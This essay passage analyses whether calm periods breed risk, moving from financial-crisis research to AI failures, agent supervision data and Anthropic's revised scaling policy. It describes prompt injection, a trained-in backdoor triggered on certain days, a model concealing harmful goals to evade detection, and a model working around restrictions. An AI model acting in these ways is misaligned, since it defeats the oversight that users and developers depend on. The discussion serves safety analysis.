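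Chronologies also disagree about what counts as a crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff list British crises in 1984 and 1995 that Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong leave out of a newer chronology based partly on falls in bank share prices. The 1995 entry refers to the collapse of Barings, a single bank ruined by one trader. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer got similar results after merging several chronologies with their own, which gives some protection against such errors.

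The size of the result depends on the choice of trend. Lowering λ from 5,000 to 100 changes the regression coefficient only from −0.31 to −0.37. But the econometrician James Hamilton has argued against using the Hodrick–Prescott filter at all, and his alternative method gives a coefficient of −0.03. This is still statistically significant, but if the units are the same, a one-point shortfall adds only about 0.1 points to the chance of a crisis.

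A simpler calculation in the paper is less robust than the regression. It groups the crises into 48 episodes, so that the fifteen countries affected in 2007–2009 count only once. Over the five years before an episode, volatility averaged 0.53 points below its trend, but it was above trend before 21 of the 48 episodes. The reported p-value of 0.048 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10.

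Almost all of the average comes from four crises, Argentina's in 1989, 1995 and 2001 and Peru's in 1999, when volatility had been five to eight points below trend. The average for the other 44 episodes is −0.01. Both countries had hyperinflation around 1990, so some of their "calm" years may only have been less extreme than the years before them. These four crises cannot explain the regression result for developed countries, though, which is larger than the one for emerging countries.

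### Calm, credit and leverage

If calm leads to crises by encouraging people to borrow, credit and leverage should rise after calm years. Danielsson and colleagues tested this with credit data for 37 countries from the 1960s and leverage data for 31 countries from the 1980s. They found that both rose further above their trends after five years of low volatility.

They report that a 1% increase in the shortfall goes with 0.73% more excess credit and 0.63% more excess leverage. These seem to be proportional changes, so a 1% increase would take a shortfall of 3 points to 3.03. In their regression table, a shortfall one percentage point larger goes with excess credit that is higher by 2.6 percentage points of national income and excess leverage that is higher by 0.59. For example, a financial sector's leverage would be about 15.6 instead of 15. The leverage estimate is based on only 118 observations,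 compared with 875 for credit.

In these regressions the calm comes before the borrowing, which partly answers Bookstaber's argument that leverage produces calm. But a long credit boom could steady prices in its early years and push credit far above its trend later. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer reduce this problem by adjusting for earlier excess credit. They cannot rule out a common cause that affects markets first and lending afterwards.

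The evidence that credit links calm to crises is weaker. If credit were the link, adding excess credit to the regression should weaken the coefficient on low volatility. Instead, the coefficient strengthens from −0.31 to −0.51. Much of the change probably comes from using fewer countries and years, because a similar sample that includes interest rates instead of credit gives −0.48. Calm may lead to crises through higher leverage or riskier loans rather than through the total amount of credit, or calm and crises may share a cause.

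### Credit booms and asset prices

Credit growth alone is only a modest predictor of crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) repeated Schularick and Taylor's analysis with data on 42 countries since 1950. When private debt relative to national income had grown by one standard deviation more than average over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was 5.3 percentage points higher. Household debt was a better predictor than business debt.

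They then looked at credit and asset prices together. The table shows how often a crisis began within three years, depending on how fast business debt and share prices had grown over the previous three.

| Growth in business debt | Share prices in lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.2% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Middle fifth | 4.1% | 8.0% | 11.1% |
| Highest fifth | 19.3% | 19.4% | 45.3% |

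A crisis is much more likely when debt and asset prices both grow fast than when only one does. Greenwood and colleagues call this combination the red zone. A country enters it when its business debt grows by about 9% of national income or more in three years while share prices rise steeply. They define a similar zone for households, using household debt and house prices, and 37% of the years in that zone were followed by a crisis within three years.

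A crisis follows these warnings far more often than it follows those in the low-volatility example. If that example's 6.7% annual risk lasted three years, it would add up to about 19%, compared with 45% in the business red zone. But only about 75 country-years fall into the business red zone, and many are consecutive years of the same boom, so the 45% is based on far fewer separate crises. In 64% of crises, the country had entered at least one of the two zones in the previous three years, which leaves more than a third without a warning.

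The warnings can also come very early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. A version of the model that also accounts for booms abroad put the country's chance of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. A regulator who acted on the first warning would have had to defend tighter rules through five years of rising house prices. Germany was not near either zone in 2007, but the model still gave it a 37% chance of a crisis because so many other countries were.

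A country in the red zone often looks healthy at first. Greenwood and colleagues found no case in which output fell by 2% or more in the first year after a country entered the business red zone. By the end of the fourth year, output had fallen by that much in a single year in 40% of cases. This fits Minsky's account of booms.

However, a steep rise in share prices counts toward the red zone whether it was smooth or volatile. The findings of Greenwood and colleagues are therefore better evidence for the view that good times lead to crises than for the narrower claim that low measured risk precedes them.

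### What lenders and shareholders charge for risk

Credit spreads come closer to measuring how much danger lenders see. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2025), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, found that spreads tend to be low before crises while credit growth speeds up. They rise sharply when the crisis begins. According to *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023), spreads in the years before a crisis are about 25% lower than average.

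Shareholders seem to make a similar mistake. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong found that rapid growth in bank credit makes a later crash in bank shares more likely. Shareholders who recognised the danger should have demanded a higher average return for bearing it, but average returns were lower. The effect was strongest when dividends were low relative to share prices, a common sign of optimism.

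The same pattern extends beyond bank shares. Using data from 17 countries over 140 years, *Is Risk Mispriced* estimates that when credit growth is one standard deviation higher, the expected return over safe assets is about 2 percentage points lower for shares and 1 to 1.5 points lower for housing. Because these results concern prices rather than volatility, they are more direct evidence that investors accept too little compensation for risk during credit booms. They do not show that a preceding calm made investors do so.

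Christian Kubitza tried to separate fragility from volatility in *Tackling the volatility paradox*. For each of more than 1,000 financial firms, he measured how far above normal the risk of a large loss in the whole financial system was on each day after the firm suffered a large loss. He then averaged the delays, weighting each day by its extra risk, and called the result spillover persistence. If the extra risk were 4% after 10 days, 2% after 40 days and zero on all other days, spillover persistence would be 20 days. In his data from 1985 to 2017, it is about a month.

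Persistence should be short when firms have plenty of funds and can absorb one another's losses. Kubitza tested this by studying American insurers after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Insurers with claims to pay had to sell assets, and their losses then affected the financial system for longer than other insurers' losses did. Because financial conditions did not cause the hurricane, this is good evidence that forced sales prolong the effect of losses on the system.

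When persistence falls by one standard deviation, the likelihood of a later banking crisis rises by 3.3 percentage points from an average of 19.4%. That average is far above the usual rate of 3 or 4% a year, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the estimates for low volatility. More importantly, the link with later crises disappeared when Kubitza calculated persistence from CoVaR or another common measure of systemic risk, both of which rise automatically with volatility. This suggests that volatility can hide the fragility regulators are looking for, because it also reflects other factors, such as uncertainty about the economy.

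### Calm markets since 2010

The 60-country data end in 2010, but markets have had long calm spells since then. In June 2014, Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said she was concerned that low volatility "may induce risk-taking behavior". American markets became even calmer in 2017, when the VIX averaged about 11, its lowest annual average since the data began in 1990. On 5 February 2018 the index more than doubled, and two funds that had bet on continued calm lost over 90% of their value, but no American banking crisis followed.

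One such case is weak evidence against the 2018 study. If American volatility had averaged five points below its trend for the five years to 2017, the regression's formula would put the chance of a crisis in 2018 at 12.7%, up from a normal 3%, and the most likely outcome would still be no crisis. But a regulator who had tightened rules in 2014 because markets were calm would have waited almost nine years for a serious run of American bank failures.

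In the spring of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable American banks failed, and Credit Suisse had to merge with UBS. These failures followed a volatile period. Interest rates had been rising quickly for a year, and the VIX had averaged about 26 in 2022, well above its long-run level. Higher rates had reduced the value of long-term assets that some of the banks held, as had happened to savings and loan associations in the 1980s.

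Official bodies treat calm as a reason to look harder at other signs of danger rather than as a warning in itself. The Basel Committee of bank regulators uses the gap between credit and its trend as its main guide for when banks should build up extra capital. The European Central Bank's composite indicator of stress includes volatility, but a quiet market lowers the indicator. The International Monetary Fund titled its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report* "Shifting Ground beneath the Calm" and based its warning on high asset prices, pressure in government bond markets and banks' growing links with less regulated lenders.

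## Applying the argument to AI failures

AI has no record of disasters comparable to two centuries of banking crises, so people who apply the volatility paradox to it have to argue by analogy. They start from a calm record, meaning a run of experience with no severe failure, though it may contain many minor ones. The argument has four premises:

1. AI failures so far have mostly been minor.
2. Developers and users take this as a sign that the systems are safe.
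3. They therefore increase the systems' exposure, the amount a failure would cost, by granting more autonomy, access and scale.
4. Safeguards do not improve enough to make up for the extra exposure.

If all four are true, the next severe failure will do more harm than it would have done without the calm. The argument depends mainly on the claim that calm causes risk-taking, and it can hold even if the systems have become more reliable. It also needs the premise about safeguards, which is easy to overlook. For example, a company that lets an AI system make ten times as many payments, but caps each at a tenth of the old amount, has not raised the total that the system could lose.

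### What corresponds to what

| In finance | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | How often systems have failed recently | Anyone can see prices move every day, but companies may not notice or report failures |
| Leverage | Exposure compared with the ability to catch or undo errors | No balance sheet records it |
| Equity | Human checks, backups, and the skill to do the work without AI | Nobody can add these up in dollars |
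| Value-at-risk limit | Tests before release, and rules on what a system may do without approval | People set these by judgement more than by formula |
| Fire sale | Many users abandoning a shared system at once | No price falls, and no lender demands repayment |

Leverage has a fairly close counterpart in the use of AI. If an AI system drafts letters and a clerk reads each one, the clerk spends a minute correcting a wrong figure. If the system sends 10,000 letters overnight without review, the same mistake reaches 10,000 customers. The system's reliability hasn't changed, but each error does more damage, just as the same fall in asset prices does more damage to a bank with more debt.

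Value-at-risk limits have only a weak counterpart in AI. When volatility falls, a value-at-risk limit automatically lets a bank take on more exposure, whereas someone has to decide to give an AI system more access. Models of volatility-based limits are therefore of little use for understanding AI. Experiments on how people judge dangers that have not occurred recently are more relevant, because a calm period leads to more exposure only if someone judges that the added access is safe.

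Fire sales have no real counterpart in AI failures, but one part of Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model still applies. In the model, the severity of a crisis depends on what less productive owners would pay for capital when the experts have to sell. A comparable factor for AI is how well people could do the work if they suddenly had to take it back. An airline that can return to manual booking for a day loses much less from a failed system than one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to book manually.

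### Holding estimated risk constant

Suppose an operator adjusts a system's exposure so that the estimated probability of failure times the exposure always equals 1. When the estimate is 1%, the operator allows an exposure of 100. After a calm spell, the estimate drops to 0.1%, and the operator raises the exposure to 1,000. The table compares what happens if the true probability has not changed with what happens if it has also fallen to 0.1%.

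| | Before the calm | After, if the true probability is still 1% | After, if it has fallen to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of failure | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exposure | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Harm from one failure | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Expected harm is ten times higher if the operator is wrong and unchanged if the operator is right. Even then, a failure does ten times as much harm, which matters if the operator could recover from a loss of 100 but not from a loss of 1,000.

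A smaller response by the operator might leave everyone safer. Raising exposure only to 300 would make expected harm 0.3 if the estimate was right and 3 if the true probability was still 1%.

A mistake as large as the one in the table is unlikely if the record consists of independent trials under constant conditions. Laplace's rule gives an estimated failure probability of 1% after 98 trials without a failure, and 0.1% after 998. If the true probability were 1% throughout, the chance of no failures in the extra 900 trials would be about 0.01%.

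The operator is more likely to go wrong by relying on an overall failure rate made up mostly of minor failures. Suppose 1% of tasks end in a minor failure and 0.001% in a severe one. The developer then fixes 90% of the minor failures and none of the severe ones. The overall rate drops from 1.001% to 0.101%, and an operator who watches only that rate raises exposure about tenfold. Severe failures are as frequent as before, but each now does about ten times as much damage. There is about a 90% chance of seeing no severe failures in 10,000 tasks, so the record gives little warning. Bookstaber's investors run the same risk when everyday price movements shrink but crashes do not.

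Higher exposure can also raise the probability of failure. An AI system that moves from a test account to live payments encounters situations that its record does not cover, and it becomes a more attractive target for criminals. This differs from the case of a small investor, who does not make shares more volatile by buying twice as many.

### A model of growing dependence

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) adapts Minsky's theory to model people who let AI do their thinking. Each person has cognitive capital, the ability to reason and check work unaided. They also have cognitive debt, the work they have produced with AI that they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. AI raises their output in normal periods. It helps less during periods of stress, such as an outage or a problem beyond the AI's abilities, and they lose output in proportion to their debt.

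Nobody in the model can see the true probability of a crisis. People estimate it from experience, using this rule:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 after a calm period)

Perceived risk therefore falls by the fraction λ in each calm period. If λ is 0.1, an initial estimate of 10% falls to 9% after one calm period and 3.5% after ten. A crisis at that point would raise it to 13.1%.

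As perceived risk falls, people hand more of their thinking to AI. They build up debt faster and learn less because they do less of the work themselves. Meng calls the ratio of total debt to total capital cognitive leverage, and assumes that the true probability of a crisis rises with it. The probability is also higher when a few AI systems dominate the market, because their users then share the same errors. In the simplest case of the formula Meng uses for some of the proofs, the true probability is 1 − e<sup>−c × leverage</sup>, where c grows with market concentration. If c is 0.1, a rise in leverage from 0.5 to 1.2 raises the probability from 4.9% to 11.3%. Meng's simulated economy passes from hedge to speculative at a leverage of 0.5 and from speculative to Ponzi at 1.2, using names borrowed from Minsky. A person in the hedge state can meet every demand unaided, one in the speculative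 state needs AI to keep up, and one in the Ponzi state goes further into debt however much they practise.

The paper is inconsistent about whether these people are rational. In the introduction, Meng calls the gap between perceived and true risk a necessary consequence of "rational Bayesian updating". In a later section, Meng calls the same rule "adaptive rather than fully Bayesian" and adds that someone who understood how leverage causes crises would not necessarily become more confident during a calm spell. The later description is correct. A careful learner who treated the initial 10% as worth ten trials of evidence would lower that estimate to 5% after ten calm periods and 1.7% after fifty. Under Meng's rule, the estimate after fifty is 0.05%.

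Calm also contributes less to the rise in leverage than the paper suggests. People in the model can reduce cognitive debt by practising without AI, but the proof that leverage rises leaves practice out. In the simulation, existing debt grows by 10% a period, while skills decay by 4%. Without practice, debt would eventually exceed skill even if perceived risk and the use of AI never changed, and falling perceived risk only speeds this up.

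Meng describes the paper as preliminary, and it contains no data of its own. The closest evidence it cites is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which Boston Consulting Group consultants who relied on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that people trusted AI too much on a particular task, but not that their skills had decayed or that an earlier run of good results had made them trusting.

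### Normalization of deviance

People who work on AI safety more often compare AI failures to engineering disasters than to financial crises. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and called what she found "normalization of deviance". Members of an organisation repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the breach as normal.

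The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. NASA launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. The record before Challenger showed many minor failures and no disaster, which is the kind of calm that matters for AI.

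In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. He argues that language models cannot reliably resist this, so other software should check whatever an agent tries to do. Instead, companies let agents act on unreliable output. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax human oversight because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become the new standard, and competition speeds up the process.

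A record without attacks is especially weak evidence in this case because attackers, unlike cold weather before a launch, can wait until agents control something worth stealing. Rehberger also imagines an attacker who corrupts a model during training so that it misbehaves only on certain days. Until one of those days arrives, a million uses would reveal no more about the corruption than ten would. Many companies rely on similar models, so one attack may work against several of them.

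The programmer Simon Willison linked to the essay on 10 December in a post with the same title. Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing examples of it causing real economic harm. This concern differs slightly from false confidence, because at least some vendors know about the danger. Rehberger notes that they warn customers that an agent could compromise their computers. Dillon and Tinsley's participants also knew the odds but felt less at risk. If vendors react the same way, more warnings may not change much.

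Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument from users and vendors to the companies that build the most advanced models. They compare these companies with the organisations behind Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They find the same four pressures in all of these settings:

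- **Production pressure.** Schedules and rivals make safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from prior success.** People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy.** The division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- **Weakening oversight.** Regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate.

Together, these pressures reverse the burden of proof. NASA engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. The same reversal has happened in AI if developers widen access to a system by default unless somebody shows a problem. Barkett and colleagues would require positive evidence before a developer widens access. They also want developers to treat past deployments "as precedent rather than proof", so that each more capable generation of systems needs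 its own evidence of safety.

The three disasters show how such drift can lead to failure, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Barkett and colleagues, who chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, accept this limit. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. If normalization is that common, many organisations that show it may never have a disaster, and finding it in an AI company would not mean that a disaster was near.

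### When a good record justifies more trust

A clean record is some evidence of safety, as Laplace's rule shows, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid". Engineers have worked out how to use such a record without inferring too much from it.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for a new type of aircraft. The aircraft may eventually make 100 million flights or more, but tests before certification might provide only 1,000. By Laplace's rule, 1,000 clean flights give a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be clean, but only about a 0.001% chance that the next 100 million will be. At the outset, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a larger fleet for the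 next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will operate without failure for a limited period.

An operator who follows such a scheme also increases exposure after a calm spell, so an increase after calm does not by itself show complacency. That depends on whether each increase is small compared with the track record behind it, and whether that record comes from the same system doing the same job.

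Aircraft makers also have an advantage over AI developers, because careful design and checking can justify some confidence that a piece of aircraft software contains no faults. If that confidence is 90%, the chance that the software never fails is at least 90%, however many flights the aircraft makes. Nobody can have similar confidence that a language model is free of faults, since everyone expects it to make mistakes.

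Developers also replace AI systems often. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a particular update may make self-driving cars less reliable even when they are improving on average. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that one version's record can be a badly misleading guide to another's safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing defended a new flight-control subsystem by pointing to its success in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. The MAX version relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor gave false readings.

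Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the chance that its model Claude Mythos Preview would act harmfully on its own. Anthropic had seen no sign that earlier models were consistently pursuing dangerous goals, and it counted this as some evidence about the new one. It gave this record less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could, in principle, behave well for many months to avoid detection, in which case good behaviour would not be enough to show that it was safe. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that its earlier models had done this, because they were not good enough at concealment.

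Anthropic comes close to treating past deployments as precedent rather than proof. But the company that wants to release the model also decides how much weight to give that precedent. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

### Whether small failures teach

Minor failures might make a severe one less likely, because developers learn from them what to fix. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, base their case for deployment partly on this kind of learning. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first vehicle sold is already safe enough and will need no further changes. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can show this in advance for cars that rely on machine learning. They would allow deployment if the expected level of safety is acceptable, even though the true level may turn out worse,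 provided the developer can be trusted to use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty aggressively.

Normalization of deviance could defeat the plan by keeping their proviso from being met. NASA had the feedback it needed about the O-rings but came to accept the damage. By contrast, Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that stay safe despite unreliable components because their members treat small irregularities as problems to investigate. A minor failure can therefore lead to either a repair or greater tolerance of damage, depending on the company.

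An organisation can respond to a warning by changing the measure that produced it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank. About two and a half years before the bank failed, its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. An AI developer could improve its measured safety in the same way, by replacing a test that its models fail.

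Meng adds a reason why users might learn the wrong lesson from an AI failure. Someone who has lost the skill to work unaided but still has to meet a target may respond by using more AI to fix the problem. In Meng's model, this happens when immediate pressure for output outweighs the value of recovering the skill.

Learning from small failures helps only if they resemble the severe ones. Fixing a model's mistakes about dates may do nothing to stop it from deleting a database. Waiting to learn from a severe failure is worse. After the Challenger disaster, investigators could reconstruct what happened and recommend reforms, but Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to explain or recover from.

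### Capability and competition

AI could become more dangerous without anyone becoming complacent. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the last one to misbehave on a given task but could do four times as much harm with the same permissions. Expected harm doubles, even if everybody judges the risk correctly. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in similar terms. It appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning its behaviour best matched what its developers intended. But it was also more capable, and people used it more autonomously, so Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

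The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering guides. An experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide has the skill to take them on harder climbs. On an easy path, the experienced guide would be the safer of the two. So some of the risk that seems to come from an AI's capability may come from the exposure that people choose to grant it.

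A more capable AI can also increase exposure beyond what anyone granted it. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's skill at software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. A bank's shares cannot by themselves increase the bank's leverage, so this danger has no counterpart in finance, and the volatility paradox does not explain it.

Meng's model allows for this objection, since people in it use AI more as its quality improves, even if their view of the risk stays the same. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare how much access people give the same model before and after a long calm period. If access grows only when a better model is released, capability is the more likely explanation. Developers can also respond to greater capability by reducing exposure. For example, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because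 of its large increase in capabilities, despite its good alignment results.

Competition is another rival explanation. A developer may understand the danger and still release a model because a competitor is about to. In Meng's model, each person's use of AI raises the output that employers expect from everyone else, so people use AI more than they would if they decided together. This kind of pressure can cause accidents without a period of calm. Kroll and colleagues describe how operators at Chernobyl delayed a safety test late into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories with production quotas to meet. The delay left the night shift with a hazard it did not recognise.

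Calm and competition can also work together. An executive who wants to postpone a release will find it harder to argue for delay when earlier releases caused no visible harm, much as a cautious banker in a boom has few recent defaults to point to. But calm and competition should have different effects after a serious failure. A complacent developer would revise its view of the risk and cut exposure, while one that had always known the risk might not do so unless its rivals did too.

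Barkett and colleagues suggest a test based on the safety policies that developers publish and revise. If developers are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If their standards are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive over time. The test could distinguish learning from a response to competition, but it could not easily detect complacency, because a developer might relax its rules after a long calm period without a specific event prompting the change.

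### Failures without a market price

Fire sales spread losses from bank to bank through prices. If an AI system gives one hospital bad advice, other hospitals do not lose money and have no reason to abandon their own systems. Without a price to connect them, AI failures might stay isolated instead of amplifying one another.

Users of the same system can still fail together. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a widely used security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. The computers failed because they had all received the same update, not because one failure caused another. This makes it a common shock rather than a fire sale, but the total damage can be just as sudden.

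Sharing a system also makes the failure record look calmer. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a severe AI failure every year. If they use separate systems that fail independently, at least one company has a failure in 63% of years, and a decade without any is almost impossible. If they all use one system and its failures hit everyone, 99% of years have no failures, and there is a 90% chance of a decade without any. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but with a shared system the failures come a hundred at a time. The shared system causes both the long calm and the large failure, even if nobody becomes complacent.

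Recovering from an AI failure could create a weak version of the financial loop. If many companies had to stop using a system at once, they would compete for the few people able to do the work by hand, and each company's hiring would make it harder for the others to find staff. No one has shown that this effect would be large, and companies that had kept their own trained staff would largely avoid it.

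The objection does not apply when the users of AI are traders. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial firms that each have good reason to adopt AI, which leads them to similar strategies. If the same signal causes all their systems to sell an asset, its price falls, and everyone who holds it loses money, including firms that use no AI.

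## What the record of AI incidents and safeguards shows

If periods of calm lead to worse AI failures, the record should show that most failures have been minor, that AI systems have been given more access, and that safeguards have not kept pace. Developers' responses to severe failures are also informative.

### Many incidents, few of them severe

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Yearly totals stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

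Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* points out that these totals rise with use and with reporting. The database's count grew by 55% in a year. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. Neither source gives the number of uses. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* gives the index's adoption figures as 88% of organisations and, for generative AI, 53% of the population. But the first figure counts an organisation once each year, whether it uses one AI tool or fifty. The database also depends on human editors and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

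The totals don't measure severity either. The index's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, deepfake videos that scammers used to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and fake copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website. All three did harm, but none was a disaster on the scale of Challenger. The last two are also frauds that people committed with AI, so they are little evidence of how often AI systems fail on their own.

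The public record was therefore calm only in that it contained few severe failures. If volatility had risen as fast as these counts, a bank that set its limits by recent volatility would have cut its exposure. The argument about AI works only if people take comfort from the lack of disasters or from their own experience.

In a survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and 8% in 2025, while nearly nine in ten reported none. So a typical manager could read about more AI failures every year without seeing one at work. Among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

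### How supervision changes with experience

The best data on exposure come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

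This is what the argument predicts, but users may have changed their habits less than the figures suggest. Suppose a fifth of users approve everything automatically from the start and the rest never do. If the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval would be twice as high among users who got that far, even if nobody changed their habits. Some users may also have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but taken time to find the setting. A study that followed the same people over time would settle this.

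Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works well if the user can undo the mistake, as programmers usually can, but it helps much less once an agent has sent an email or a payment. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public programming interface as irreversible, though it relied on Claude to classify them.

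The longest periods of unsupervised work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused jumps when Anthropic released them, so this is some evidence that trust or more ambitious projects played a part. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January as the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

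Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested vigilance directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. The researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

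That decline fits the idea that a run of harmless requests makes people less careful. Tiredness or boredom could also explain it, and the testers had no work of their own to lose. But ordinary users don't seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, though, so they still judge what the agent does.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check called auto mode. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, missing 116, while human reviewers missed 910. At these rates, switching to auto mode would let more dangerous commands through only if agents attempted about eight times as many. Users who switch may therefore be safer even if they give the agent more freedom.

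In the experiment, the new safeguard more than made up for the loss of the old one, which counts against the premise that safeguards fail to make up for extra exposure. However, Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An automated check also misses the same kinds of problems for every user, whereas human reviewers make different mistakes from one another.

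Many users had already removed the human check without putting anything in its place. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures are stronger evidence of growing exposure than the use of auto mode, though they don't show whether users removed the checks because little had gone wrong or because they were impatient.

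### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

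On biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The lack of a catastrophe so far was not among its reasons for changing its rules. A complacent company would more likely have concluded from that record that the old rules were too strict.

Competition was the main reason for dropping the pledge itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's view that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind and lose the chance to make AI safer. An executive made the same argument to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and the lack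 of effective regulation.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since no company would announce that it had become careless. Calm may also have contributed indirectly, because governments might have regulated AI sooner after a disaster, which would have given Anthropic less reason to fear pausing alone. This is plausible, but nothing in the announcement supports it.

GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The change resembles a bank that keeps its present capital but withdraws a promise to stop growing if it cannot raise more. The bank's exposure stays the same at first, but there is less to stop it from growing later. In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company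 abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

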